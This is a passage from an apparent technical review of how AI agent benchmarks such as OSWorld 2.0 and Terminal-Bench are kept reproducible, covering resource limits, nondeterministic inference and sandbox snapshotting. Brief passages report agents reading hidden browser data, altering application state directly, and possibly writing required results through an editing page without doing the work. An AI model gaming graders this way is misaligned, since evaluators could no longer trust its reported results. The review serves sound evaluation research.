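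The entry lists 368 tasks, although its description mentions 369. It allows only one task at a time, compared with up to 50 on XLANG Lab's own system. It gives a download address for the VM image but leaves the hash field empty, so the image isn't pinned.

### Self-hosted websites in OSWorld 2.0

The OSWorld team released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original benchmark. It still uses a real desktop but replaces the websites that hold the task's information with 31 self-hosted ones. Most are imitations, such as MailHub for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and TravelHub for Booking.com. They have different names partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't go to the real Gmail by mistake.

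The agent no longer needs real accounts on the services these sites replace. Each site stores its data as JSON, a structured text format. Before an episode, the set-up writes the initial JSON, which might contain a mailbox, a bank statement and earlier expense claims. Afterwards, the grader reads the final JSON and any files the agent uploaded. This is similar to the database method of AppWorld and τ-bench, except that the agent has to use the application through a browser on a full desktop.

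Several agents can share one copy of a site. A cookie in each agent's browser contains a user identifier, and the site keeps separate data and uploads for each identifier. So twelve agents could register the same username without conflict, which they couldn't do on a shared WebArena server. A reset deletes only one agent's data and uploads.

The separation depends on the site's own code and on a cookie that the agent may be able to read. This could matter because agents don't always use the visible interface. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each read hidden browser data in 14 of 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 changed an application's internal state directly in six tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so in one.

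The sites also have a page where task authors can edit and save the current state. An agent that found this page could write the required result without doing the work. Yuan and colleagues audited the tasks for shortcuts through files, browser storage and programming interfaces, but such audits may miss some.

Each release of the benchmark has a manifest that lists the exact versions of the tasks, websites, OSWorld code and VM images. When the developers correct a fault, they publish a new release and leave the old one unchanged. Each run records which release it used, and only scores from the same release count as comparable. This prevents the problem that was Epoch AI's main complaint about the first version, that later fixes silently changed the benchmark behind earlier scores.

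The tasks still depend partly on the outside world because agents can search the open web. Yuan and colleagues sent all web traffic through a residential proxy, which makes it appear to come from a household connection. An agent that looks up instructions for a program may find a different page next year, but the emails, bank records and forms that the grader relies on stay the same.

OSWorld 2.0 is also limited as a test of judges because language models determine 11.5% of the total score, and up to half of the score on a single task. They check, for example, whether an edited image meets the requirements. The model used for this, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of the decisions in a sample from 20 tasks. That may be accurate enough to compare agents, but grading a judge against these scores would partly mean comparing one model's judgment with another's. Experimenters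 can avoid this by using only the parts of the score that a program checked, or by having people confirm the rest.

### Realism against upkeep

On live websites, agents face the same problems as users, such as changed page layouts, sold-out venues and checks that the visitor is human. An agent that can book a room on TravelHub might fail on the real Booking.com for any of these reasons. Designers of self-hosted sites can add some of this difficulty. TravelHub has a promotional pop-up that keeps moving, and in ten tasks the agent receives new information mid-task, such as an email or a chat message. But designers can include only the difficulties they think of, and Yuan and colleagues warn that agents may learn to exploit quirks of the self-hosted sites.

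Live websites keep changing, which makes them realistic but also makes tasks built on them short-lived. If an agent passes a hotel search in May and fails it in June, the agent may have made a mistake or the site may have changed. No one can repeat the May version unless someone has saved a working copy of the site.

Judges can still assess a finished episode from its record, and OSWorld saves the screenshots, the agent's actions and a video of each run. The experimenters also need to save the page or value that the grader used, or nobody can check the label after the site changes. But they can't count on being able to start another attempt from the same state, which they would need to get a matched success and failure.

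About 36 of the 361 tasks that Epoch AI reviewed use live data, so leaving them out still leaves about 325 that are better suited to repeated runs. Experimenters who also want to test how judges perform on real websites could keep a small live set, record the date of every run, and check before each new batch that the tasks are still possible. For these checks, XLANG Lab recommends continuous automatic monitoring and a much larger maintenance budget than its own team had planned.

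## Terminal-Bench: identical tasks, different scores

XLANG Lab found that OSWorld results could depend on the speed of the machine, even when every machine started from the same image. Experiments on Terminal-Bench have measured such effects. Agents in this benchmark type commands in a terminal to complete tasks such as compiling a program or speeding up a database query. Each task has an instruction, a prebuilt Docker image, a reference solution, tests, and limits on processors, memory and time. Two laboratories that run version 2.0 therefore start its 89 tasks from the same files, but they can still get different scores for the same model because their machines may enforce the limits differently and the model rarely takes the same steps twice.

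### Why a brief memory spike can end an episode

Container systems have two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the machine reserves for a container, and the kill limit is the amount at which the system kills the container. If a task's specification gives only one number, such as 2 GB, experimenters have to decide whether to treat it as the guarantee, the limit or both.

Suppose a container's guaranteed memory and its memory limit are both set to 2 GB, and the agent runs a project's tests. The tests need 1.5 GB most of the time but 2.1 GB for one second, when two of them load data at once. The system kills the container, and the episode ends with an infrastructure error, even if the agent's code was correct. With a guarantee of 2 GB and a limit of 6 GB, the container would have used spare memory for that second and kept running.

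Such spikes are normal for coding agents. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded memory use once a second in containers without limits. The agent program alone used about 185 MB. Running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, in bursts of one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, from the medical imaging library pydicom, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. A limit near the average would have killed that container, while reserving enough memory for the peak would have left more than 90% of it idle on average.

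Linux also offers a soft limit, which slows a container down and makes it release memory instead of killing it, but the slower episode may run out of time. Borrowing memory is also risky because several containers on one machine may need extra at the same time. If there isn't enough, the system has to kill a process, so one episode can end another even when they have separate disks and databases.

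### Anthropic's six settings

Anthropic noticed the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the company's system treated each task's specified resources as both the guaranteed allocation and the limit above which the container was killed. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

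Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no limit. It kept the Claude model, the agent program and the tasks the same.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the specification to three times as much | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From three times as much to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
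| From the specification to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to three times the specification mainly prevented crashes. This barely changed the success rate because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing resources further reduced the crash rate by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Preventing those crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of the gain, so more than half of it must have come from runs that had not crashed before.

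The additional gain came from approaches that tight limits rule out. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models first install the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Removing the limit lets the first approach work, so the task no longer tests whether an agent can manage with little memory.

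Both versions are legitimate tasks, but they need separate answer keys. A judge might approve the agent's plan in a run where the container died during installation. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the memory limit was part of the task and whether the agent could have known about it. Experimenters should therefore record why each container stopped.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guarantee and a higher kill limit for each task, close enough together that scores at the two settings agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a limit of three times the specification reasonable. Scores across the moderate settings still varied by just under 2 points, which is within noise but as large as the gap between some models on a leaderboard. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

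The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each at several memory settings, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. All the rigorous tests used Anthropic's models. The effect went in the same direction for each model, but its size varied. It probably varies at least as much among other companies' models, since they may use different packages and methods.

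### Time limits

Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it. Anthropic did not measure this, but slow responses can make an agent fail a task with a time limit that it would otherwise pass.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and for about 68% with some agent programs. An agent program connects a model to its tools, and the same model can work faster with one than with another. With GPT-5.4, the choice of program changed the score by 20 percentage points under the normal time limit, but the gap closed when the agents had more time. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. An earlier abstract, *Benchmarks as Software: A Case Study on Terminal-Bench*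 (Buchanan, Linderman and Re), identifies the programs as Codex and the slower Terminus-2.

Timeouts can make a test of judges too easy, just as agents stuck on an error page can, because a run that stops halfway through a command contains no claim of success. If half of the failures are timeouts, experimenters should report the judge's results on the other half separately.

### How much the same agent varies

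Even with equal budgets, runs of the same task can differ. Zheng and colleagues ran one coding task three times on the same machine. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent changed different code each time. Three runs of one task are only an illustration, but other benchmarks show similar variation. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, the same model scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another.

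*SaaS-Bench* rules out the environment as the cause because every run began from an identical state. That inference is too strong, because a reset does not control how quickly pages load during the run.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran each of 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who runs each version of an agent once could therefore see a gain of two or three points when the agent has not improved.

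An agent's overall score varies much less between runs than its results on individual tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding agent, describes the variation between runs as relatively low. The agent's scores over six runs averaged 17.94% with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, yet it solved 32.67% of the tasks at least once. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent's quality scores over five runs had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and persona, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on 16.

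This happens because changes on different tasks largely cancel out. If an agent solves task i with probability p(i), and the tasks don't affect one another, the variance of its score over N tasks is

(1/N²) × Σ p(i)(1 − p(i)).

Tasks that always succeed or always fail add nothing to the sum. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym program, had a success rate of 52.9% when one success in five attempts was enough, and 15.5% when all five had to succeed. The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks expected to have both outcomes in five attempts, or about 187 of the 500. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks and its results on the others never varied, the standard deviation would be √(187 × 0.25)/500, or 1.4 points. The measured value was 1.5. A score can therefore vary by only a point or two even when well over a hundred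 tasks could either succeed or fail, and so supply matched pairs.

People who compare agents have to average this variation out. With a standard deviation of σ points per run, the number of runs that each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

For σ = 1.5, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same numbers. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs amount to 18,000 episodes.

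### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Scores vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the software that runs a language model always picks the most likely next token, so the same input should always give the same output. The abstract of *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports standard deviations above 1.5 points at this setting, though the detailed results range from 1.0 to 1.8 across the six combinations.

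Rounding is part of the explanation. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a model adds so many numbers for every token that the order can still affect the result.

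The order changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the graphics processor divides up each sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) identifies this as the main cause. It rejects the common explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the same batch gives exactly the same result each time. But users can't control how many other requests arrive with theirs.

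Usually the rounding makes no visible difference, because one token is clearly the most likely, but when two are almost tied, it can reverse their order. The lab asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Over their full length of 1,000 tokens, the answers came in 80 different versions.

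A change in an agent's wording can lead to a different command. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 on a task from Django, in which the agent had to add a method to the code that splits lists into pages. The model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then continued with a plan to search for the code in one run and a plan to check it in the other. The first agent searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task. The sandbox can't have caused the split, because the runs diverged before the first command.

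The remedy is batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With it, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical, but generation was slower. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

The developers of SGLang and vLLM, two widely used serving programs, have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so a run can be repeatable at temperatures above 0. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* limited support to recent NVIDIA processors, while the current documentation adds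 older NVIDIA models and some from AMD and Intel. It lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, but still describes the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce speed. Experimenters can use either program for models that they run themselves, but for a model behind a company's interface, they depend on the company to offer something similar.

### Repeating one run or sampling many

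Deterministic software repeats an answer only if the input is identical, and an agent's input includes everything its tools return. A test program may print that it finished in 2.31 seconds on Monday and 2.34 on Tuesday. The model then reads different text, and the two runs can diverge. Repeating a whole episode therefore requires controlling the model, the clock and the other sources of variation in the sandbox.

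Recording the model's outputs avoids this problem. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) recorded them once and replayed them in later experiments, executing the same tool calls under different loads and processor allocations. Differences in speed then came from the machines, not from new choices by the model. The same design could show which recorded runs a memory limit would kill. But it couldn't reproduce Anthropic's second effect, because a recorded agent can't switch to a leaner method when its installation fails.

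Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor compromise, since it leaves much of the variation and can change the agent's ability. With the simpler of the two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues found no significant difference for another model, Devstral-2, with the same program, so experimenters can't apply a standard correction to every model.

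Even repeating a run exactly shows little about how an agent usually behaves. Suppose an agent issues the right refund in 70% of its runs. If experimenters repeat one run exactly 100 times, they get either 100 successes or 100 failures. Twenty independent runs would probably include both outcomes, and would estimate the success rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Experimenters who run their own model can vary their runs and still repeat any one of them exactly if they use batch-invariant software, a different recorded seed for each run, and a deterministic environment. For most tests of judges, sampling matters more than exact repetition because judges can work from saved records. Exact control is more useful for tracing a fault or comparing two continuations from one saved state.

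### Repairs from version 2.0 to 4.0

Terminal-Bench has changed quickly, partly in response to these findings. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists the release dates and task counts:

| Version | Release | Tasks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, curated set |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New tasks, separate containers for the agent and the tests |
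| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | New resource budgets, further repairs, eight tasks removed |

People and language models had reviewed the version 2.0 tasks before release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found faults in 28 of them. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. External dependencies had changed in 43%, and 29% had problems with the environment, mainly budgets that were too small. Some tasks had more than one fault. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes list nine tasks with changed dependencies, fewer than the 12 that 43% implies. Either way, pinned images did not prevent drift, because the tasks also used packages and pages from the internet.

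For tasks whose budget was too small, the repair team generally allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. The reference solution then fits, but an agent whose approach needs more resources may still hit the limit.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places. The repairs therefore matter less for finding the best agent than for determining whether a given run failed. Old failures on the 28 tasks are unreliable as ground truth unless experimenters rescore or repeat the runs.

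The team used language models to look for the faults and compared the tasks they flagged with the final list of repairs. The models flagged 71.4% of the repaired tasks, and 57.1% of the tasks they flagged were on the list. These rates correspond to about 35 flagged tasks, of which 20 needed repair. This was not an independent test, because the models had also helped to produce the list. Cheaper models were particularly inconsistent at detecting changed dependencies, and the team relied on rerunning the reference solutions to find them.

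From version 3.0, the tests run in a separate container. The harness saves the agent's results, such as code, database copies or VM images, and loads them there. As with saved patches on SWE-bench, experimenters can then regrade old runs if someone corrects the tests. Agents have open internet access but are told not to look for solutions. The Terminal-Bench team calls this instruction surprisingly effective, but Jain's findings on SWE-bench Pro are a good reason to check the logs.

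For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing budgets that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. Leading models rarely reach it, but an agent that gets stuck can occupy a sandbox for that long. The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every current model in its comparison solved them in all five attempts.

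The version number now shows what to do with old results. If the first part changes, for example because the tasks or budgets changed, experimenters have to rerun the agents. If the second part changes, only the grading has changed, so they can regrade saved results. If the third part changes, they can keep the old scores.

A change of evaluation software can be as hard to interpret as a change of budget. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half of the time. With *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and also added, changed and removed tasks. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.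 According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

Those estimates combine both changes, so they don't show how much each contributed to the extra 31 minutes. Separating their effects would require running the same models on identical tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. A single run under each would not be enough to detect a small effect.

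## DeltaBox: saving and restoring a running sandbox

Comparing two conditions takes many runs because two attempts at the same task can diverge at the first command. Experimenters can remove some of this variation by letting one agent work until the moment they want to study, then copying the sandbox and continuing each copy under a different condition. This requires saving the sandbox while programs are running in it. Until recently, each save or restore took at least a few hundred milliseconds. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about 11 milliseconds for a save and 2 for a restore.

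### Why files and memory have to match

Suppose an agent at the support desk works in a Python session that stays open between commands. At step 10, the session holds a list of the day's refunds in memory. At step 12, the agent writes the list to a new file, refunds.csv. The program also sets a variable to show that the file exists, so that it will add later refunds to the end of the file. The experimenters then want to return to step 10.

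If they restore only the files, refunds.csv disappears, but the session keeps running with the variable still set. At the next refund, the program tries to open the deleted file and crashes. If they restore only the memory, the variable is unset again, but refunds.csv is still on the disk. A program that adds to any existing file will then list every refund twice. In both cases the restore causes the run to fail, but the failure lowers the agent's score.

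The conversation history also has to match the restored sandbox. A language model receives the episode's history again with each call, and the agent program that stores this history may run outside the sandbox. According to Dong and colleagues, the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands run outside the sandbox and use Git to reset the code. Experimenters who return the sandbox of such an agent to step 10 also have to cut the history back to step 10, or the model may read about a file that no longer exists.

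### The older methods

The simplest method is to copy the project's files and keep a list of the agent's commands. To restore a state, the experimenters put the original files back, restart the agent program and rerun the earlier commands. This recreates the memory only if every command gives the same result as before, and it takes longer the further the run has progressed.

Docker's commit command saves a container's writable layer as a new image layer. It saves files but not running programs, so restoring means starting a new container, which Dong and colleagues say takes between one and ten seconds.

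CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that stops a group of running processes, writes their memory, open files and other details to disk, and can later rebuild the processes from this record. It can also save only the memory that has changed since the last save. CRIU doesn't save the contents of the project's files, so experimenters have to copy those separately, at the same moment.

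Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for running small virtual machines, can snapshot a machine's entire memory, including its kernel. Dong and colleagues point out that it doesn't coordinate these snapshots with the disk. A sandbox provider has to add that coordination, as AWS does in its Firecracker-based service, which saves the disk along with the memory.

Whole-machine snapshots take longer to restore the more memory they hold. *READIE* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar relationship for containers with Python packages already loaded. Across 50 snapshots, restoring took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, or 3.4 seconds for 1,000 megabytes. Each restore also needed the same root file system the container had at the time of the snapshot.

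Dong and colleagues compared the methods on tree search, in which a program tries several next steps from one state, evaluates them, and returns to the most promising state to try more. They recorded searches by the model Qwen3-Coder-30B on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each search had 30 rounds, with an average of 26 saves and 28 restores. They replayed these saves and restores with each method on a server with 96 processor cores. CubeSandbox, like E2B, snapshots whole virtual machines. Dong and colleagues ran both on their own hardware.

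| Method | Average save | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| File copy and replayed commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker with disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

The first method's save time is the time it takes to copy the original project, which happens once per run. Restoring takes 14 seconds, of which 51% is spent repeating the commands, 45% restarting the agent program and reloading its indexes, and 4% copying files.

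The other methods mostly process data that hasn't changed. An average step in these searches changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data, yet CubeSandbox spent 84% of its save time on the machine's memory. E2B spent 61% of its restore time waiting for the agent program to respond after the machine resumed.

### How DeltaBox saves and restores a step

DeltaBox runs inside a Firecracker virtual machine. It saves the project's files and the agent's process instead of snapshotting the whole machine, and each save stores only what changed in them since the previous one.

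To save step 10, DeltaBox waits until the process has finished its command and is idle, so that no file is half written. It then makes the writable file layer read-only and puts a new empty layer on top to hold later edits. Linux normally fixes the stack of layers when it first makes the files available, and can't replace the stack while programs have files open. Dong and colleagues therefore modified the file system so that the layers can change while programs run. Adding a layer takes 0.07 milliseconds.

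To save a process's memory, DeltaBox uses fork, the standard Linux operation for duplicating a process. The duplicate shares the original's memory by copy-on-write. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate, called a template, while the original process keeps running. The fork takes 8.87 milliseconds, which is most of the total save time. CRIU then writes the template's changed memory to disk in the background, as a backup. All this happens while the language model is generating its next response, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

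To return from step 12 to step 10, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the files back to the layers recorded at step 10, and forks a new process from the template. The file switch takes 0.19 milliseconds and can overlap with the fork. But the new process receives no command until the files are in place, so it can't act on the files from step 12. In the refund example, refunds.csv is in a discarded layer and the variable is unset, so the files and the process state match.

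A fork copies only the thread (one line of execution within a program) that requests it. If another thread was holding a lock on some data, the copy could wait forever for the lock to be released, because the thread holding it wasn't copied. Dong and colleagues avoid the most common case by moving the connections to the model provider into a separate process. If other threads or child processes are still active, such as a web server the agent left running, DeltaBox uses the CRIU backup instead, which covers the whole group of processes. The 1.86-millisecond figure therefore applies only to a simple agent process. DeltaBox also uses the backup when it has deleted a template to free memory, and those restores took 9.29 milliseconds.

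Templates take up memory, and without limits their memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. DeltaBox can delete templates that it hasn't used recently. It can also skip saving after commands that only read files, and such saves made up 77% of the total in a typical run. To return to a skipped step, DeltaBox restores the last state saved before that step and reruns the read-only commands from there.

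Dong and colleagues then replayed 12 complete searches with the model's recorded delays. Saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with E2B and CubeSandbox and 1–2% with DeltaBox. A DeltaBox restore is about 230 times as fast as E2B's, but the searches finished only 1.6 to 2 times as fast because the model and the commands still took as long as before. DeltaBox would shorten each episode by less than a second for an experimenter who restores a sandbox once per episode, so it is mainly useful for frequent branching. It can fork up to 64 copies from one template, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy.

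Fast restores also let experimenters score an unfinished run. Running a project's tests leaves temporary files behind, which could affect the agent's later work. With DeltaBox, experimenters can save the state, run the tests, record the result and restore the state. If they did this after every step, they could find which command broke a working program and check whether a judge identifies the same one.

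### What the rollback doesn't cover

DeltaBox is fast partly because it isolates branches less. E2B and CubeSandbox normally give each branch its own virtual machine, while DeltaBox keeps all the branches of a task in one machine, where they share a kernel. An agent in one branch can affect the others by changing a kernel setting or using up the machine's memory, so the branches may not be separate observations.

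DeltaBox also restores only the files in the task's repository. If an agent saves notes in a temporary folder elsewhere, the notes remain after the rollback, and an agent in another branch can read them. DeltaBox passed all 61 file system tests that Dong and colleagues report, but those tests can't reveal leftover files that it was never meant to restore. Experimenters can limit the agent to writing inside the repository, or compare the rest of the disk before and after a rollback.

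Like the other snapshots, DeltaBox doesn't undo changes to outside services, so a refund that the agent sent or queued at step 11 still goes through after DeltaBox restores the sandbox to step 10.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by recording how to reverse each remote change. The system sends the agent's calls to outside services through a proxy. Before a database command changes a row, the proxy saves the old values, and afterwards it saves the identifiers of any new rows. It does both in the same transaction as the command, so the changes and the saved records take effect together or not at all. To roll back, the system reverses the remote changes from newest to oldest, then restores the local files and processes. The proxy rejects any call that it can't reverse.

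The prototype handles only SQL, the standard language for databases. An email or a bank transfer has no old row to restore. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else is changing the same data. And reversing a command doesn't always recreate the exact earlier state. In many databases, deleting ticket 7 doesn't free its number, so the next ticket will be number 8. A scoring program that compares ticket numbers with a golden state would reject a correct run.

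Reversal also doesn't work for branches that run at the same time, because undoing a refund for one branch would undo it for the other. Planarian therefore stops a new branch from using a service that can only reverse changes. It allows remote branches only where the service can make independent copies of its data, as the databases Neon and Dolt can.

Planarian saved and restored state with little delay. Saving after every request in 50 database tasks increased the total time by 3%. Planarian uses CRIU to save and restore processes, but CRIU normally has to save all the memory again in the first save after a restore. Planarian fixes this, which made that save 11 times as fast with 8 GB of memory in use.

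### Copying a live desktop

A desktop has much more running state than a coding session, including windows, browser tabs, the clipboard and the cursor. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) copies all of it by running the whole desktop and the software that draws its windows in a container. It briefly freezes the desktop, rebuilds its processes in a second container, and lets the two desktops share memory and files by copy-on-write. Each desktop has its own changing screen image from the start.

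This could prevent the OSWorld fault in which a script pressed the arrow keys before the document had loaded. Experimenters could run the setup once, check that the cursor is on the ninth line, and copy the desktop in that state. Every agent would then start with the cursor in the right place, even on a slow machine.

On an ordinary PC with 32 GB of memory, TClone made copies up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU and up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM, the virtual machine system built into Linux. Complete tasks finished up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU and up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM. TClone made 16 copies in about 10 seconds using about 9 GB of memory, while CRIU took more than 50 seconds and used about 14 GB. At around 0.6 seconds per copy, TClone is far slower than DeltaBox, but the desktops it copies are much larger, and the browser workspace in one test had 168 processes.

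TClone keeps connections between programs on the desktop but closes those to outside servers, because a server can't treat two copies as one user. Each branch has to reconnect to those servers. Like DeltaBox, TClone doesn't undo sent emails or payments.

### What every copy inherits

Even a perfect copy can behave wrongly, because the outside world has changed and because some values, such as random numbers, should be unique to each copy. According to an older edition of Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, copies that ask the operating system for random numbers get different ones because Linux mixes in fresh data such as precise timings. But many programs request one seed and calculate the rest themselves, which is faster. Copies of these programs then produce the same numbers, and Firecracker has no general solution for this.

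Repeated identifiers can make the ground truth wrong. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that services often use a request's identifier to recognise accidental repeats. If two copies of the support desk submitted refunds with the same identifier, a shared payment service would carry out only the first. Even if the agent in the second copy did everything correctly, a check of the service would show no refund from it.

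The paper compares three remedies. In the first, a program marks the memory that holds its random number generator's state. The system wipes that memory before a snapshot, so the program has to request a new seed. The second is a virtual machine identifier, the VM Generation ID, that changes after a restore. Linux reseeds its own generator when the identifier changes, but Chalios (2022) pointed out in *#snapsafe* that other generators and stored identifiers stayed the same. FOSDEM's *#snapsafety* (2024), a set of slides from Amazon, calls the mechanism "slightly racy" because a program may request a number before the reseeding. The third is a counter that programs can read, which lets the operator wait until every program has responded to the restore before sending work. None of the three replaces an identifier that a program generated before the snapshot and kept for later.

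The VM Generation ID doesn't help with DeltaBox's usual restores, because forking a process doesn't change the machine's identifier. Linux has a separate option to wipe memory on a fork, which some random-number libraries use. Two DeltaBox branches may therefore get the same random numbers from one library and different ones from another. Experimenters who need the numbers to match or differ should set the seeds themselves after the fork.

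The clock can also be wrong after a machine resumes. Prisma, which runs customers' programs in Firecracker machines, explains that a machine calculates the time of day by adding an offset to a steady counter. The machine sets this offset at boot or when it resumes from a snapshot. If nothing updates the offset, the clock continues from the moment of the snapshot. In the forum post *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension*, a customer of the hosting company Fly.io reports that resumed machines gave the wrong time until they had handled a few requests. In *Outdated System Time after Suspension*, from the same forum, a user measured a clock that was five minutes slow.

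Experimenters may want every copy to start at the same simulated moment, so an old clock time is not always a fault. The danger is that the clock may correct itself partway through one copy's episode but not the other's. DeltaBox has a different problem, because its virtual machine keeps running and its clock stays correct. If a program starts a 30-second countdown before the save and DeltaBox restores it ten minutes later, the countdown may already have expired.

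Login sessions expire in the same way. If a session lasts 15 minutes and the second copy starts 20 minutes after the save, its agent has to log in again, but the first copy's agent did not. Firecracker doesn't guarantee that network connections still work after a restore, and AWS advises developers to have their programs check connections and reopen any that have failed. Experimenters can renew the sessions in every copy before the agent continues, or start the copies together.

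Copies also inherit loaded software. Some Python packages alter other packages when a program imports them. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that a program started from a snapshot taken after such an import will use the altered packages, even if it never imports the package that altered them.

### Paired episodes

Experimenters who can reliably copy a running sandbox can change one thing in one copy and compare the outcomes. Suppose an agent at the support desk has looked up an order that is too old for a refund. In both copies the customer's next message repeats the request, but in one it also claims that a manager has already approved the refund. The agent should escalate the case either way, so the same answer key applies. If agents issue refunds more often when the message includes the claim, the claim is probably the reason, because everything before it was identical.

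Each pair also contains two records that are identical up to the fork, so when one agent escalates and the other pays, a judge has to tell them apart by what happens afterwards. Mohammadi made such pairs by editing scripted runs, whereas forking produces them from an agent's own choices.

To see how much pairing helps, let each outcome be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome in each group, which we assume is equal in both, and let ρ be the correlation between the two outcomes in a pair. The variance of the difference within one pair is

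σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Averaging over n independent pairs divides this by n, so the variance of the mean difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

For two groups of n separate runs, ρ is 0 and the variance is 2σ²/n. With ρ = 0.5, the variance halves to σ²/n, so experimenters need half as many episodes for the same precision.

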